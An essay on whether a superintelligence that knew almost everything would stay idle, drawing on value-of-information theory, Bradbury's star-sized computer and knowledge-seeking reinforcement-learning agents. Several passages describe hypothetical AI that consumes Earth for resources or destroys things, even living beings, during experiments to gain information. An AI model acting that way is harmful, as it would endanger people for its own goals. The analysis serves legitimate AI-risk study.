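# Would a superintelligence that knew almost everything do nothing?

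## The argument that a system which knew almost everything would do nothing

A superintelligence is a hypothetical machine that would far surpass any human at reasoning and planning. Most people who write about such a machine expect it to be active, but a few expect it to do little or nothing. They reason that, with enough sensors and computing power, it would already know what was happening everywhere, or could work it out, and so would have no reason to do anything about distant events, or perhaps about any events. Near-omniscience means knowing almost everything that a system could observe or compute from where it is, with some uncertainty left. Idleness means taking no action on the outside world beyond what keeps the system running, though an idle system may go on thinking.

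The argument has no canonical text, but the blogger James Wallace Harris comes closest in *How Quickly Will Superintelligences Get Bored?* (2015). He supposes that a machine two to ten times as clever as a person might still want better telescopes and particle accelerators. At around ten or twenty-five times, he guesses, it would comprehend the universe and get bored. It might then look for other universes or take up art, but if reality has limits it might "just sit and contemplate reality or shut itself off". According to *Shoestring theories*, a Times Higher Education review of the physicist Paul Davies's book *The Eerie Silence*, Davies's catalogue of possible alien minds includes quantum computers that sit in the coldest place available and take little interest in the physical universe.

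Neither writer sets his idea out as a proof. Tidied up, the reasoning runs like this:

1. The system can observe or compute almost everything that happens.
2. An agent acts on distant things only in order to learn about them or to respond to news of them.
3. For this system nothing is left to learn, and nothing that happens is news.
4. So the system has no reason to act on distant things.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so any fault must lie in one of them. Whether anything could observe that much is a question of physics and engineering, best tested against Robert Bradbury's proposal for a star-sized computer with a hundred billion telescopes. The argument first goes wrong at premise 2, even if the telescopes work perfectly.

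### Three kinds of inactivity

People who say that a superintelligence would "do nothing" or "leave us alone" can mean different things. The strict meaning is that the system only thinks and never acts on the world. A weaker one is that it ignores distant events, though it could still be very active nearby. A third is that it is indifferent to human beings, meaning it has no wishes about them, but such a system could still rebuild the planet they live on.

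The argument as numbered above supports only the weaker condition, because its premises concern distant things. To support idleness, its defender has to extend premise 2 to nearby things. The argument does not address indifference, and indifference gives little comfort, since a machine that enclosed the sun to collect its energy would freeze the Earth without having any view about the inhabitants. Even strict idleness permits "what keeps the system running", which could be a great deal for a large system.

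The hope that AI would harmlessly ignore humans is common enough that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, address it in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Resources for Chapter 5*, a page of the book's online supplement, lists "Why wouldn't AI just leave us alone?" among the questions the book answers. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they predict that the machine would most likely consume the Earth for resources in pursuit of some end. Such a machine could be perfectly indifferent to humans while being extremely active.

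### Agents, goals and the worth of knowing

Premise 2 is a claim about agents, which are systems that choose actions because of the outcomes they expect. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) contrasts a firm that sets its price to maximise profit with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock reduces the flow of water as well as anything could, but it would stay as it was if the pipe were wider. The firm would change its price if it learned that its customers had changed. Under the paper's test, agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A thermostat fails this test because it does not adapt when someone replaces the heater with a cooler, but the thermostat together with the people who designed it passes.

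A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with something else. If a machine's final goal were to calculate the digits of pi, getting a faster processor would be an instrumental goal.

An example from Kenton and colleagues illustrates the remaining terms. A mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. It gives a probability of 0.9 to the cheese being on the right and 0.1 to its being on the left; these probabilities are its credences. The floor is icy, so one time in four the mouse slides the wrong way. Its utility function, the rule that gives each outcome a number, is 1 for cheese and 0 for no cheese. The expected utility of an action is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Going right has an expected utility of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.70, and going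 left has 0.30, so the mouse goes right.

If the mouse can see where the cheese is before it sets off, it will always head for the correct side. The ice will make it fail a quarter of the time, so its expected reward is 0.75, which is 0.05 more than it could expect without looking. This difference is the value of the information, which is how much better an agent expects to do by choosing after learning something rather than before.

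Janina Hosiasson published a theorem about this quantity in 1931, and others later found it independently. Pettigrew (2024) sets it out in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*. Suppose an agent can get some evidence for free before it makes a decision. The evidence will be true and will settle which of several exclusive possibilities holds, and the agent will revise its credences by the standard rule of probability. Then the agent never expects to do worse by taking the evidence, and it expects to do better if the evidence might change its choice. This holds only in expectation, so the evidence can still leave the agent worse off. In Pettigrew's example, someone learns, truly, that the day is either sunny or windy, goes out because of this, meets the wind and would have been happier indoors.

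The condition about overturning a choice matters most for premise 2. Evidence can change an agent's credences a good deal and still be useless to it. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) makes this point with an exercise. An agent starts out evenly divided between two possibilities and must bet on one of them. It has two gauges, each right 80% of the time, and it bets according to the first. If the second gauge agrees, the agent keeps its bet. If the second disagrees, the agent is back at fifty-fifty, and neither bet is better than the other. The second reading therefore always changes the agent's credences (technically, it has positive information gain) but never improves its bet.

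The value of information therefore depends on having a choice to make. In *The Superintelligent Will*, a philosophical paper on what advanced machines would want, Nick Bostrom (2012) concludes that information has zero value to you if it will never affect your decisions. He adds that this calculation leaves out anyone who values knowledge for its own sake. This is an odd basis for arguing that action will stop, because an agent gathers information in order to act and still has to act once it has finished gathering it.

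### A dam that will fail tomorrow

Suppose an engineer lives beside a dam above a populated valley. She can warn the valley or do nothing. A warning causes disruption that loses 10 units of utility, whether or not the dam fails. If the dam fails and she has given no warning, the loss is 1,000 units. Before deciding, she can have the dam inspected without losing any utility, and the inspection would tell her for certain whether it will fail. The value of the inspection and the advantage of warning over doing nothing both depend on her credence that the dam will fail.

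| Credence that the dam will fail | Value of the inspection | Advantage of warning over doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | −10 |
| 1% | 9.9 | 0 |
| 50% | 5 | 490 |
| 100% | 0 | 990 |

At 1% she is indifferent between warning the valley and staying at home, and the inspection is worth more than at any other credence. At 50% she would warn the valley anyway, and the inspection is useful only because it might prevent a needless evacuation. At 100% the inspection is useless because she has nothing more to find out, and the case for action is the strongest in the table.

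The inspection is equally useless at 0%, and in that case she is right to stay in bed. So she can be certain and do nothing, but this happens because what she is certain of gives her nothing to do, regardless of how much she knows.

The same case answers the remark about news in premise 3. The engineer will not be surprised when the dam gives way tomorrow, so in one sense the failure will not be news to her. But knowing about it in advance gives her more reason to respond, and lets her do so a day early. An agent can respond to an event without being surprised by it, as long as the event matters to the agent and the agent can do something about it.

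Tomorrow's death toll depends on whether the engineer gives the warning. This answers a defender who might reply that a truly all-knowing engineer would already know the toll, and that a warning could then change nothing. Before she decides, she can know how many people will die if she warns them and how many if she doesn't, and she needs that knowledge in order to act. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) builds the same restriction into its definition of the value of information. It represents a decision as a diagram of causes and effects, and defines the value of learning a variable only where the variable is not downstream of the decision, since otherwise the diagram would contain a loop.

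Everitt and colleagues also distinguish value of control from an instrumental control incentive. A variable has value of control if the agent would gain by being able to set it. An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if its decision can influence the variable and thereby its utility. The soundness of the dam has value of control for the engineer, but she can no longer affect it. Her instrumental control incentive is over where the villagers spend the night, which she can still influence. On the diagram, such an incentive is possible exactly when a path runs from the decision through the variable to the utility, regardless of what the agent has still to learn. The diagrams show where an incentive can exist but not how strong it is, so a very weak reason to act on some distant thing would look the same as an overwhelming one.

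### Five ways to repair the argument

Agents also act to change things, and premise 2 must be revised to allow for this. The conclusion then no longer follows unless we add another premise, that the system would not want anything changed or would not think the change worth making. People have used at least five such premises, often without distinguishing them.

Harris argues that a machine driven only by curiosity would have nothing left to do once it had learned everything. One reader objected in a comment on his essay that the machine could reprogram itself not to be bored, and another that it might be able to switch its emotions on and off. Harris also expects machines to be free of our biological drives, yet the boredom that is supposed to stop them looks like one of ours. Bradbury's computer is relevant to how close an observer could come to running out of things to learn, and agents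 rewarded for learning, or for avoiding surprise, show how such a motive affects behavior in practice.

The machine might instead do nothing because it has achieved its goal. Knowledge matters less here, since the machine needs to know only that it has finished. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. This reverses the order in the argument, since the animal settles first and needs less information afterwards. The section "The case of an agent that has reached its goal" discusses this possibility and the complication of instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental ones, such as survival and acquiring resources.

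One suggestion is that a mind that understood everything would see that nothing matters. The neuroscientist Ed Boyden has written an essay in this vein. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis opposes this view, holding that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. He notes that the thesis fits David Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act without some desire, which lends it support. But he does not rest the thesis on Hume, because even if some beliefs do motivate, an agent might have standing desires strong enough to override them. Bostrom also says nobody should assume that a superintelligence would share certain traits of human sages, including contemplation and renouncing the pursuit of possessions. A machine that wants only to contemplate is still possible under the thesis, but greater intelligence would not by itself produce one.

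The system might also do nothing because it never had goals. A machine built purely to predict might know nearly everything and still choose nothing for the sake of an outcome. It would then be idle because of how people built it, and would be just as idle if it knew very little. A predictor built to have no goals and present-day language-model agents left without a task both test this explanation.

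Finally, acting far away might take more effort than it is worth. Bostrom's reasons why an unrivalled superintelligence might decline to develop a technology include that it foresees no use for it and that development would take too much effort. This is the most ordinary of the five premises, and it would lead a system only to ignore distant events. Bostrom also expects the effort needed to reach distant resources to fall steeply as technology matures. The test case for this premise is civilizations that stay at home.

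### What depends on it

If any mind that knew enough naturally became idle, a superintelligence would be harmless once it was sufficiently advanced. Much of the worry about catastrophe would then narrow to the period when machines were powerful enough to do great harm but did not yet know enough to become idle. Harris's figures suggest what this period might be like, since his machine is still building telescopes and accelerators when it is several times as intelligent as a human. A machine with a less scientific project at that stage could do damage that its later inactivity would not undo.

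The belief might also make people want to hurry through the dangerous period before systems became idle, though anyone who rejected it would expect that haste to bring closer the machine that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. The belief would be reassuring only if every such system stayed idle through every repair, copy and change of goals, because one active superintelligence among a hundred idle ones could do all the harm.

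## Bradbury's star-sized computer and its hundred billion telescopes

The argument's first premise is that a system could observe or compute almost everything that happens. *Matrioshka Brains* (Bradbury, 1999) described a machine that might come close. Swarms of computers would orbit a star in nested shells, like the Russian dolls that give the design its name. The innermost shell would catch the starlight, compute with it and give off heat. The next shell out would run on that heat at a lower temperature, and so on until the heat was too cool to use. The whole machine would draw about 10²⁶ watts, roughly a quarter of the Sun's output. It would contain about 10²⁶ kg of material, about the mass of Neptune, so anyone building it would have to take planets apart.

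Bradbury worked on the paper between 1997 and 2000 and never had it peer reviewed. A notice at the top reads, "Believe it or reference it only if you can convince yourself of its accuracy." In December 1999 he told an admirer on a mailing list that it was more a collection of notes than a formal presentation. Its claim about telescopes is still specific enough to check. Bradbury says that less than 1% of the machine's mass would make 100 billion telescopes, each with a mirror as wide as the Moon, and that these could monitor most of the solar systems in the galaxy.

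### Checking the telescopes

The Moon is 3,474 km across, so a mirror of that width has an area of π × (1.737 × 10⁶ m)², or 9.5 × 10¹² m². A hundred billion of them have an area of 9.5 × 10²³ m². If each square metre weighs a kilogram, like aluminium sheet about a third of a millimetre thick, the mirrors weigh 9.5 × 10²³ kg. That is just under 1% of 10²⁶ kg, as Bradbury said.

In a later mailing-list post, Bradbury (2001), *How many telescopes can we have?*, he considered much thinner mirrors. He calculated that all the aluminium in the solar system, made into reflecting film 600 nanometres thick, would be enough for 43 trillion Moon-wide telescopes. Someone who spent a million years looking through them all would have 0.7 seconds for each. The next day he wrote that he had confused aluminium's share of atoms with its share of mass, and told readers to treat the figures as order-of-magnitude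 estimates. Even so, there is plenty of material for the original 100 billion mirrors, which at that thickness would weigh about 2% as much as the Moon, before adding any supports.

A telescope's width sets the finest detail it can make out, and its collecting area sets how faint an object it can see (Sandberg, 2013, *Extreme observational astronomy*). Turyshev (2025), in *Direct High-Resolution Imaging of Earth-Like Exoplanets*, gives the standard formulas for the limit on detail. A single mirror of diameter D can separate two points if the angle between them is at least 1.22λ/D, where λ is the wavelength of the light. For two mirrors that combine their light across a distance B, the smallest angle is λ/B.

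In green light, with a wavelength of 500 nanometres, one Moon-wide mirror resolves an angle of 1.22 × (5 × 10⁻⁷) / (3.474 × 10⁶), or 1.8 × 10⁻¹³ radians. At 1,000 light-years (9.5 × 10¹⁸ m), that angle spans about 1,700 km. A planet the size of the Earth would be nearly eight pixels wide, enough to show a continent. Beyond about 7,700 light-years, the same planet would appear as a single dot.

Combining the mirrors would resolve much finer detail. If they were spread across the orbit of Jupiter, up to 1.56 × 10¹² m apart, the smallest angle they could resolve would be 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ radians. That angle spans about 150 m at 50,000 light-years, most of the way across the galaxy from here. The correspondent whose question prompted one of Bradbury's posts had joked about reading licence plates in the Alpha Centauri system. The array would resolve details a little over a centimetre across there,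 so the lettering would be legible in principle.

These are minimum requirements, and Turyshev expects practical difficulties to increase the necessary width at least tenfold. The array's operators would have to know the length of each light path to within a fraction of a wavelength, across a distance that light takes almost an hour and a half to cross.

Turyshev calculates that a fully lit twin of the Earth, 10 parsecs (33 light-years) away, sends us 7.84 × 10⁻⁴ photons per square metre per second for each nanometre of the spectrum. That is 0.039 photons per square metre per second over a band of green light 50 nanometres wide. The rate falls with the square of the distance, so at 50,000 light-years it is 1.7 × 10⁻⁸. Multiplying by the area of the mirrors and dividing by the number of pixels gives the last column below.

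| Arrangement | Finest detail | Photons per second |
|---|---|---|
| One mirror, planet at 1,000 light-years | 1,700 km | 9 million per pixel |
| One mirror, planet at 50,000 light-years | 83,000 km, wider than the planet | 160,000 from the whole planet |
| All mirrors on one planet at 50,000 light-years | 150 m | 3 million per pixel |

The array collects enough light for the sharp picture only if every mirror points at the same planet. If the mirrors were divided evenly among 100 billion planets, the array would collect about one photon from each 150-metre patch every ten hours. Turyshev requires a signal at least five times the noise. Even if the only noise were the randomness of the photons' arrival, that would take some 25 photons, or about ten days of collecting. Pointing the whole array at each planet in turn is no better if turning the mirrors takes any time. At an hour per planet,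 one round would last 11 million years.

Moving objects are even harder to see. Schneider, Léger and colleagues (2009), in *The Far Future of Exoplanet Direct Characterisation*, imagine trying to see an animal 10 metres long on the nearest planet outside the solar system. If it crawls at a centimetre a second, the telescope has less than 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, to collect enough light before the animal has moved on, so it needs a far larger collecting area than it would to picture a rock.

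Interstellar dust also blocks much of the visible light that crosses the disc of the galaxy, so the figures for 50,000 light-years are too generous. Longer wavelengths get through the dust but give a blurrier picture.

Bradbury's claim is therefore believable if "monitor" means observing each planet as a dot. The galaxy has between 100 and 400 billion stars, so each telescope would have only a few to watch. According to Schneider and colleagues, watching such a dot for months or years would show the length of the planet's day, its seasons and its volcanic eruptions, while industrial gases in its atmosphere would reveal a technological civilization. But the array can't provide a detailed picture of everywhere at once, and the argument for idleness needs something closer to that.

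A bigger telescope would help, and Sandberg works out what someone could build by turning all the carbon in the solar system into sheets one atom thick. He roughly estimates that it could make out details a millimetre across from more than 8,000 light-years away and "read alien newspapers in the dark". Nearly all that carbon is inside the Sun, so the builder would have to mine the Sun. The telescope would be light-years across, so its parts would need years to exchange signals.

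### Old light and closed doors

In an October 2001 post, Bradbury said the telescopes could provide "almost real time monitoring" of every star in the galaxy. The pictures would arrive continuously, but one from 50,000 light-years away would be 50,000 years old.

A machine at that distance from the Earth would now see people but no fields. *Dust to Dust* (Lacki, 2026) gives round figures for how long the Earth has had radio broadcasts (100 years), farming (10,000) and people who behaved much as we do (100,000). Light from the first farms would reach the machine 40,000 years from now. If it responded at once, at the speed of light, the response would arrive here 90,000 years from now, and the machine would see the effect 50,000 years after that.

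An observer's past light cone is the set of events whose light or other signals have had time to reach the observer. The observer can learn about anything outside it only by calculation. A delay of 50,000 years is compatible with near-omniscience, but it is hard to reconcile with premise 3, that nothing that happens is news. Each day the light cone takes in another day of events from every star in the galaxy, so an observer that had already learned everything it could would have more to learn the next day.

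Telescopes also show mostly surfaces. They can't show what is in an ocean under ten kilometres of ice, or what someone is writing indoors. A second Matrioshka brain would look like a large warm object, and its heat would reveal very little about what it was computing. Industrial gases could reveal that a planet has factories, but not whether its inhabitants intend to build starships.

To find out about such things, the observer would have to go there or send something. Turyshev reaches a similar conclusion even about surfaces. He finds that all the conventional methods of imaging an Earth-like planet fall short by factors of hundreds to hundreds of thousands. He sees two ways to overcome this. One is to send a spacecraft to within about a tenth of the Earth–Sun distance of the planet, which is far beyond present technology. The other is to use the Sun's gravity as a lens, which requires sending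 a telescope at least 550 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. Bradbury had also thought of putting mirrors at such points. A telescope there can observe only what lies directly behind the Sun, so a survey of the galaxy would need a great many telescopes in different places.

Probes to other stars would be harder still. Schneider and colleagues calculate that a grain of dust a tenth of a millimetre across, hitting a craft at three-tenths of the speed of light, carries as much energy as a 100-tonne object moving at 100 km an hour. A slower probe might avoid the problem but take 10,000 years to reach even the nearest star. An observer that wanted to look inside things across the galaxy would need to launch an enormous number of probes, and so would have to act on distant things.

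### Can computation fill the gaps?

A defender of the argument can reply that the machine does not have to see everything, because the wording of premise 1 is "observe or compute". The machine could take its picture of a planet as it was 50,000 years ago and use the laws of physics to work out what the planet is like today.

In Bradbury's October post, the machine feeds the orbits of all the stars in the galaxy into one very large calculation to foresee hazards. This works well for stars. A star takes a few hundred million years to go round the galaxy, so in 50,000 years it covers only about a five-thousandth of its orbit. Stars seldom come close enough to disturb one another, and a small error in a star's starting position leads to only a small error in its later position.

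Weather is different, because small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every T days, it spoils the forecast after T × log₂(E/e) days, where e is the starting error and E is the largest error the forecaster can tolerate. If errors doubled every two days, for example, measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more accurately would extend the useful forecast by ten doublings, or 20 days. At that rate, errors would double about nine million times in 50,000 years. A forecast that far ahead would need starting measurements accurate to 2.7 million decimal places, and quantum uncertainty rules out anything beyond a few dozen.

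More computing power doesn't help with this, because the picture never contained the missing information. The machine could still calculate the planet's climate, much as a casino can predict its annual takings without predicting where the ball will land. It could work out how often the harvest fails in a certain valley but not whether it failed last year, and the history of the people there may depend on that.

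Computing power is limited as well. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023), a study of structures that surround a star to use its energy, treats computation at the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so 10²⁶ watts allows 3.5 × 10⁴⁶ erasures a second. Divided among 100 billion solar systems, that is 3.5 × 10³⁵ a second for each. The Earth's atmosphere contains about 10⁴⁴ molecules. If the machine erased one bit for every air molecule on one Earth-like planet in each solar system, each update would take about ten years and use all its computing power.

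The calculation doesn't rule out simulating the galaxy, because a good model leaves out nearly all the molecules, and a computer whose steps can be run backwards need not erase so many bits. *What kinds of grand futures are there?*, an essay on how much a very advanced civilization could achieve, estimates that such a future would include more than 10¹⁰⁰ computations, and perhaps far more by these means, but it doesn't list infinite computation among the achievements. So the machine would have to choose what to model and in how much detail, which would leave some things uncomputed.

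Other minds are harder to predict than weather because they can try to be unpredictable. A civilization could hide its next move by choosing it with a random process, such as the decay of an atom, and no observer could work out the choice in advance. A Matrioshka brain would also need its whole capacity to run a full simulation of another one the same size, and it might have similar trouble predicting itself.

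If the machine cares how any of these things turn out, its inability to predict them gives it a reason to act. A cyclist can't predict each wobble, and stays upright by making small corrections as the wobbles come. Such corrections depend on quick feedback, so a machine that wanted to steer events on a planet 50,000 light-years away would have to place something much nearer the planet. Its own corrections would arrive 100,000 years after the events that called for them.

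### Building the array and keeping it

Gaining this much knowledge takes a lot of work. At a kilogram per square metre, the telescopes need about one and a half times the mass of Mars, and the computer needs the equivalent of about 17 Earths. A defender could say that somebody else might build the machine and switch it on once it was finished, so that the machine itself would be idle from the start. The effect on anyone nearby would be almost the same, because the planets would be used up either way.

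It then has to keep the telescopes working. Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, studies what happens to a swarm of objects around a star when nobody steers them any longer. Eventually two collide at many kilometres a second. Their fragments move fast enough to wreck other objects, which produces more fragments, until the whole swarm is dust. Lacki calls this a collisional cascade.

For a thick shell of objects on random orbits, the average time before a given object is hit is roughly the orbital period divided by 2π times the covering fraction, which is the objects' total area as a share of the sphere around the star. A swarm that completely covers a star like the Sun at the Earth's distance has a covering fraction of 1 and an orbital period of one year, so an object in it would be hit after about two months on average. The cascade would be faster because fragments from each collision would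 hit other objects, and Lacki estimates that it would take about two days.

Bradbury's telescopes would last longer. They would cover about an eighth of a sphere at Jupiter's distance, where an orbit takes nearly 12 years. The formula gives 12 / (2π × 0.125), or about 15 years, before a typical mirror's first collision.

Careful builders would choose orderly orbits, but Lacki finds that these protect the swarm only while they stay orderly. In *Dust to Dust* he explains that a planet like Jupiter would make steeply tilted orbits at the Earth's distance swing between round and elongated over about 150,000 years, until they crossed. The heat the objects radiate can also make them drift. Once orbits cross, the swarm lasts hardly any longer than one with random orbits. So a machine might safely neglect its telescopes for thousands of years, but not for the millions or billions of years that people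 imagine a superintelligence spending in contemplation.

*Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable* (McInnes, 2026), however, considers reflectors that hover over a star, held up by the pressure of its light, instead of orbiting it. A thin swarm of these is unstable, but in McInnes's simplified model a dense cloud can in principle recover from disturbances without anyone steering it. Lacki calls a related idea of McInnes's elegant, but warns that the balance might fail as the reflectors tarnished or lost control of which way they faced. Even a cloud of mirrors that stayed in place for a very long time could be useless for astronomy, because each mirror has to point at the right star. Bradbury's follow-up post assumed mirrors stabilised by electrostatic forces, which is a form of continuous control.

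All this maintenance counts as keeping the system running, so a machine could be idle in the strict sense while steering 100 billion mirrors and collecting repair material from the remains of its solar system.

### What Bradbury expected the machine to do

Bradbury thought his machine would do more than look after itself. In his paper, Matrioshka brains might monitor young civilizations, exchange answers with one another, extend the lives of their stars and perhaps move to new ones. They would exchange answers because an answer can take a great deal of computing to find but very little to send. This makes sense only if each machine lacks answers that another has.

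Extending a star's life can count as upkeep, since the machine runs on starlight, but it is engineering that any nearby astronomer could see. In the October post, the machine also uses its knowledge of the stars to find a route through the galaxy that avoids future hazards while using the least mass and energy to change course. Like the engineer beside the dam, it acts because it foresees the disaster. Because a star is hard to push, the machine would have to start long before any danger arrived, so better foresight would make it act sooner.

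Bradbury's paper does say that small, hot designs might have no incentive to mine other solar systems, which favours a quiet machine. The 2023 thermodynamic study gives this some support. It finds little or no advantage in nesting shells for computation, and concludes that the best use of a given mass is generally a very small, hot sphere close to the star. A sphere a tenth as wide needs a hundredth as much material to catch the same light. In his 1999 reply, Bradbury had also agreed with a reader that a bigger brain thinks more slowly, because its signals travel further, and that growth therefore brings diminishing returns.

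So a superintelligence might well stay small and leave the neighbouring stars alone because it already had all the material it needed. That reason would have nothing to do with how much it knew. It would probably know less than Bradbury's larger machine, because even a small computer needs telescopes that are large and far apart to see well. With a smaller array, it would see only its own neighbourhood in any detail.

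Knowing almost everything about the galaxy's stars, and roughly what its planets are like, looks physically possible. Gaining that knowledge would require large-scale construction, and nobody has shown how to keep it current for long without continual maintenance. The machine would also need a motive for the maintenance. If it has some use for information about distant planets, it has a reason to act on what it learns. If it has no use for the information and doesn't enjoy it, it has no reason to keep steering the mirrors, and its knowledge will go out of date once they have ground each other to dust. An idle machine would maintain the telescopes only if it valued knowledge for its own sake, and such a machine may not stay idle for long if it can learn more by going out and disturbing things.

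## Agents rewarded for learning and agents rewarded for avoiding surprise

Machines that seek knowledge for its own sake exist as mathematical designs and as small computer programs. They come from reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which an agent tries actions, receives a reward after each one and learns to get more. The designer usually chooses what is rewarded, such as points in a game. In 2011, the computer scientist Laurent Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* proposed an agent whose only goal is to explore its world completely, so nobody has to give it points. *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) extended the idea to worlds in which some events are random. Such an agent looks like the best candidate for an idle superintelligence, since it has nothing more to gain once it has learned everything.

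An agent rewarded for seeing what it expected to see might also end up doing nothing. It might stop acting long before it knew everything, because it could settle in a dark, quiet room where nothing unexpected happens.

### Paying an agent in bits

A knowledge-seeking agent starts with a list of hypotheses about its world and a credence in each. If the credences are p₁, p₂ and so on, its uncertainty, or entropy, is

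H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

and the unit is the bit. The agent revises its credences after each observation. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, give the reward in the 2013 design as the information gain:

information gain = H before the observation − H after it

Suppose an agent finds three light bulbs, each of which may or may not work. If it considers all eight possible combinations equally likely, its credence in each is 1/8 and the entropy is 3 bits. Testing a bulb shows for certain whether it works, which rules out half of the remaining combinations.

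| Bulbs tested | Combinations left | Uncertainty | Gain from the next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 3 bits | 1 bit |
| 1 | 4 | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| 2 | 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 3 | 1 | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The agent could instead ask whether all three bulbs work. The answer is yes one time in eight, and the agent then earns all 3 bits. Otherwise it rules out only one combination and earns 0.19 bits. The average is 0.54 bits, so the agent does better by testing one bulb, which earns it 1 bit.

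The agent can't earn more than 3 bits in total, whatever questions it asks. If the entropy is H₀ at the start, H₁ after one observation and H₂ after two, the gains are H₀ − H₁ and H₁ − H₂, which add up to H₀ − H₂. The middle values cancel for any number of observations, and entropy can't fall below zero, so the total can't exceed H₀, which is 3 bits here.

An agent can lose bits from a single observation. If it is 90% sure of something, its entropy is 0.47 bits, and news that leaves it evenly divided raises this to 1 bit. But the agent can't expect a loss beforehand, and it can earn back any bits it loses. Its total reward is still limited by how ignorant it was at the start.

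### After the last bit

Once the agent has tested all three bulbs, every action scores zero. The argument for idleness is right that the agent then has no reason to do anything, but the agent also has no reason to refrain from anything. Leaving the bulbs alone scores the same as knocking down the building. The agent is indifferent between actions, and would prefer idleness only if doing nothing scored higher than the rest.

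Aslanides and colleagues saw the difference in a simulated maze on a grid ten squares wide. Their agent knew the layout but not which square held a dispenser that gave a reward three times in four. With 100 hypotheses about the dispenser's location, it could gain at most 6.6 bits of information. Once it had found the dispenser, it had nothing left to learn. It then wandered about, because its five possible actions, including standing still, had equal scores and the program chose among them at random.

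Ring and Orseau analyse several related agents in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* and use a different rule, which breaks ties by choosing the action that comes first in dictionary order. If such an agent had nothing to learn, it would choose an action called "demolish" over one called "wait".

A small penalty for each action would make the agent idle once it had nothing left to learn, as long as standing still carried no penalty. The agent would stop even earlier, when the next experiment offered less reward than the penalty for doing it, so it could be idle and still quite ignorant. If thinking is penalized too, the best option may be to switch off, which was one of Harris's guesses.

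Using energy lowers a machine's reward only if its reward function penalizes energy use. A defender might argue that some penalty for acting is inevitable because real machines use energy, but that doesn't follow. A pure knowledge-seeker has reason to save fuel while fuel helps it learn, but once it has nothing left to learn, it has no more reason to save fuel than to burn it.

A second goal would keep a knowledge-seeking agent active even after it had learned almost everything. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes BayesExp, an agent designed by Tor Lattimore that seeks both information and ordinary reward. BayesExp explores for a while if the information it could expect to gain is above a threshold that shrinks over time. Otherwise, it takes a step towards earning reward. Exploration takes up a vanishing share of its time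 as the world becomes familiar, so such a machine would pursue reward most single-mindedly when it had almost nothing left to learn.

### Would it ever finish?

The tie in the bulb example is exact because the tests are perfect. An agent that knows almost everything still has some uncertainty, and if acting carries no penalty, it will pursue even a tiny gain in information. Suppose it is 99.9999% sure of a law of nature, which leaves about 0.00002 bits of uncertainty. If a planet-sized experiment would settle whether the law holds, and every other action scores zero, the agent should build the experiment.

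The agent could avoid this by rounding its credence up to 100%, but it would then give every other hypothesis zero credence. *AIXIjs* (2017), the thesis that accompanies the maze experiments, explains that an agent can never change its mind about a hypothesis to which it gives zero credence. Designers therefore try to leave every hypothesis a little credence, so the agent always has a little left to learn.

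The limit on total reward also depends on the initial uncertainty being finite, which it is for any finite list of hypotheses. But the 2013 design considers every computable world, and an infinite list can have infinite entropy. For example, this happens if the credence in the nth hypothesis is proportional to 1/(n log² n), starting from n = 2. The credences still add up to 1, but the entropy grows without limit as the list gets longer. An agent that started like this might go on earning bits for ever.

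Even in a small maze, how long an agent keeps learning depends on the hypotheses it considers. Aslanides and colleagues gave another agent a model in which it was uncertain where the walls were, how many dispensers there were and how often they gave rewards. It found the dispenser early and walked past it. By step 440 it had seen more than 90% of the maze, and it was still gaining information from squares it had already visited, because each visit refined its estimates. The first agent had run out of things to learn partly because its designers had made it uncertain about so few things.

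An agent's behavior also depends on whether its hypotheses are about how the world works or what is happening in it. Suppose each bulb has a 1% chance of failing overnight. An agent that only wants to know how bulbs behave is finished once it learns that figure. Orseau and colleagues showed that their 2013 agent does not treat noise as information, so it would not care which bulbs failed on a particular night. An agent that wants to know which bulbs are working has about 0.24 bits of new uncertainty every morning and has to check them again.

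A star-sized computer that wanted to learn only the laws of physics could stop maintaining its telescopes once it knew those laws. It would never finish learning if it instead wanted to know what was happening everywhere.

Leike and Hutter show that a program can approach a nearly optimal choice for a knowledge-seeking agent if it runs for long enough, but the program doesn't indicate when it has run long enough. So a real machine could not be certain that it had nothing left to learn, even if that were true.

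### The damage done by experiments

A knowledge-seeking agent may do a great deal to the world before it finishes learning. Its reward depends on what an experiment reveals, not on what the experiment destroys. For example, a harmless gauge might report whether a bulb works and be right 80% of the time, while smashing the bulb and examining the filament would settle the question. If the agent starts out thinking both answers are equally likely, one gauge reading gives it 0.28 bits of information and smashing the bulb gives it 1 bit. A patient agent could take many readings, but the agents that Leike and Hutter study count only the information they receive before a deadline. If the deadline is close enough, they would smash the bulb.

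The same calculation applies to a planet with something living under its ice. Breaking the planet open might reveal more than drilling slowly and cleanly, but it would disturb more. An agent rewarded for learning would spare the living things as long as it had more to learn from them alive, and would be indifferent to them afterwards.

In an online discussion of *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a paper on the hazards of exploration, one of its authors advised against letting an agent explore. He preferred to have a person or some other trusted entity do the exploring. This would protect the world from a curious machine, but the machine would then know only what the trusted entity chose to find out, so it would be unlikely to end up knowing almost everything.

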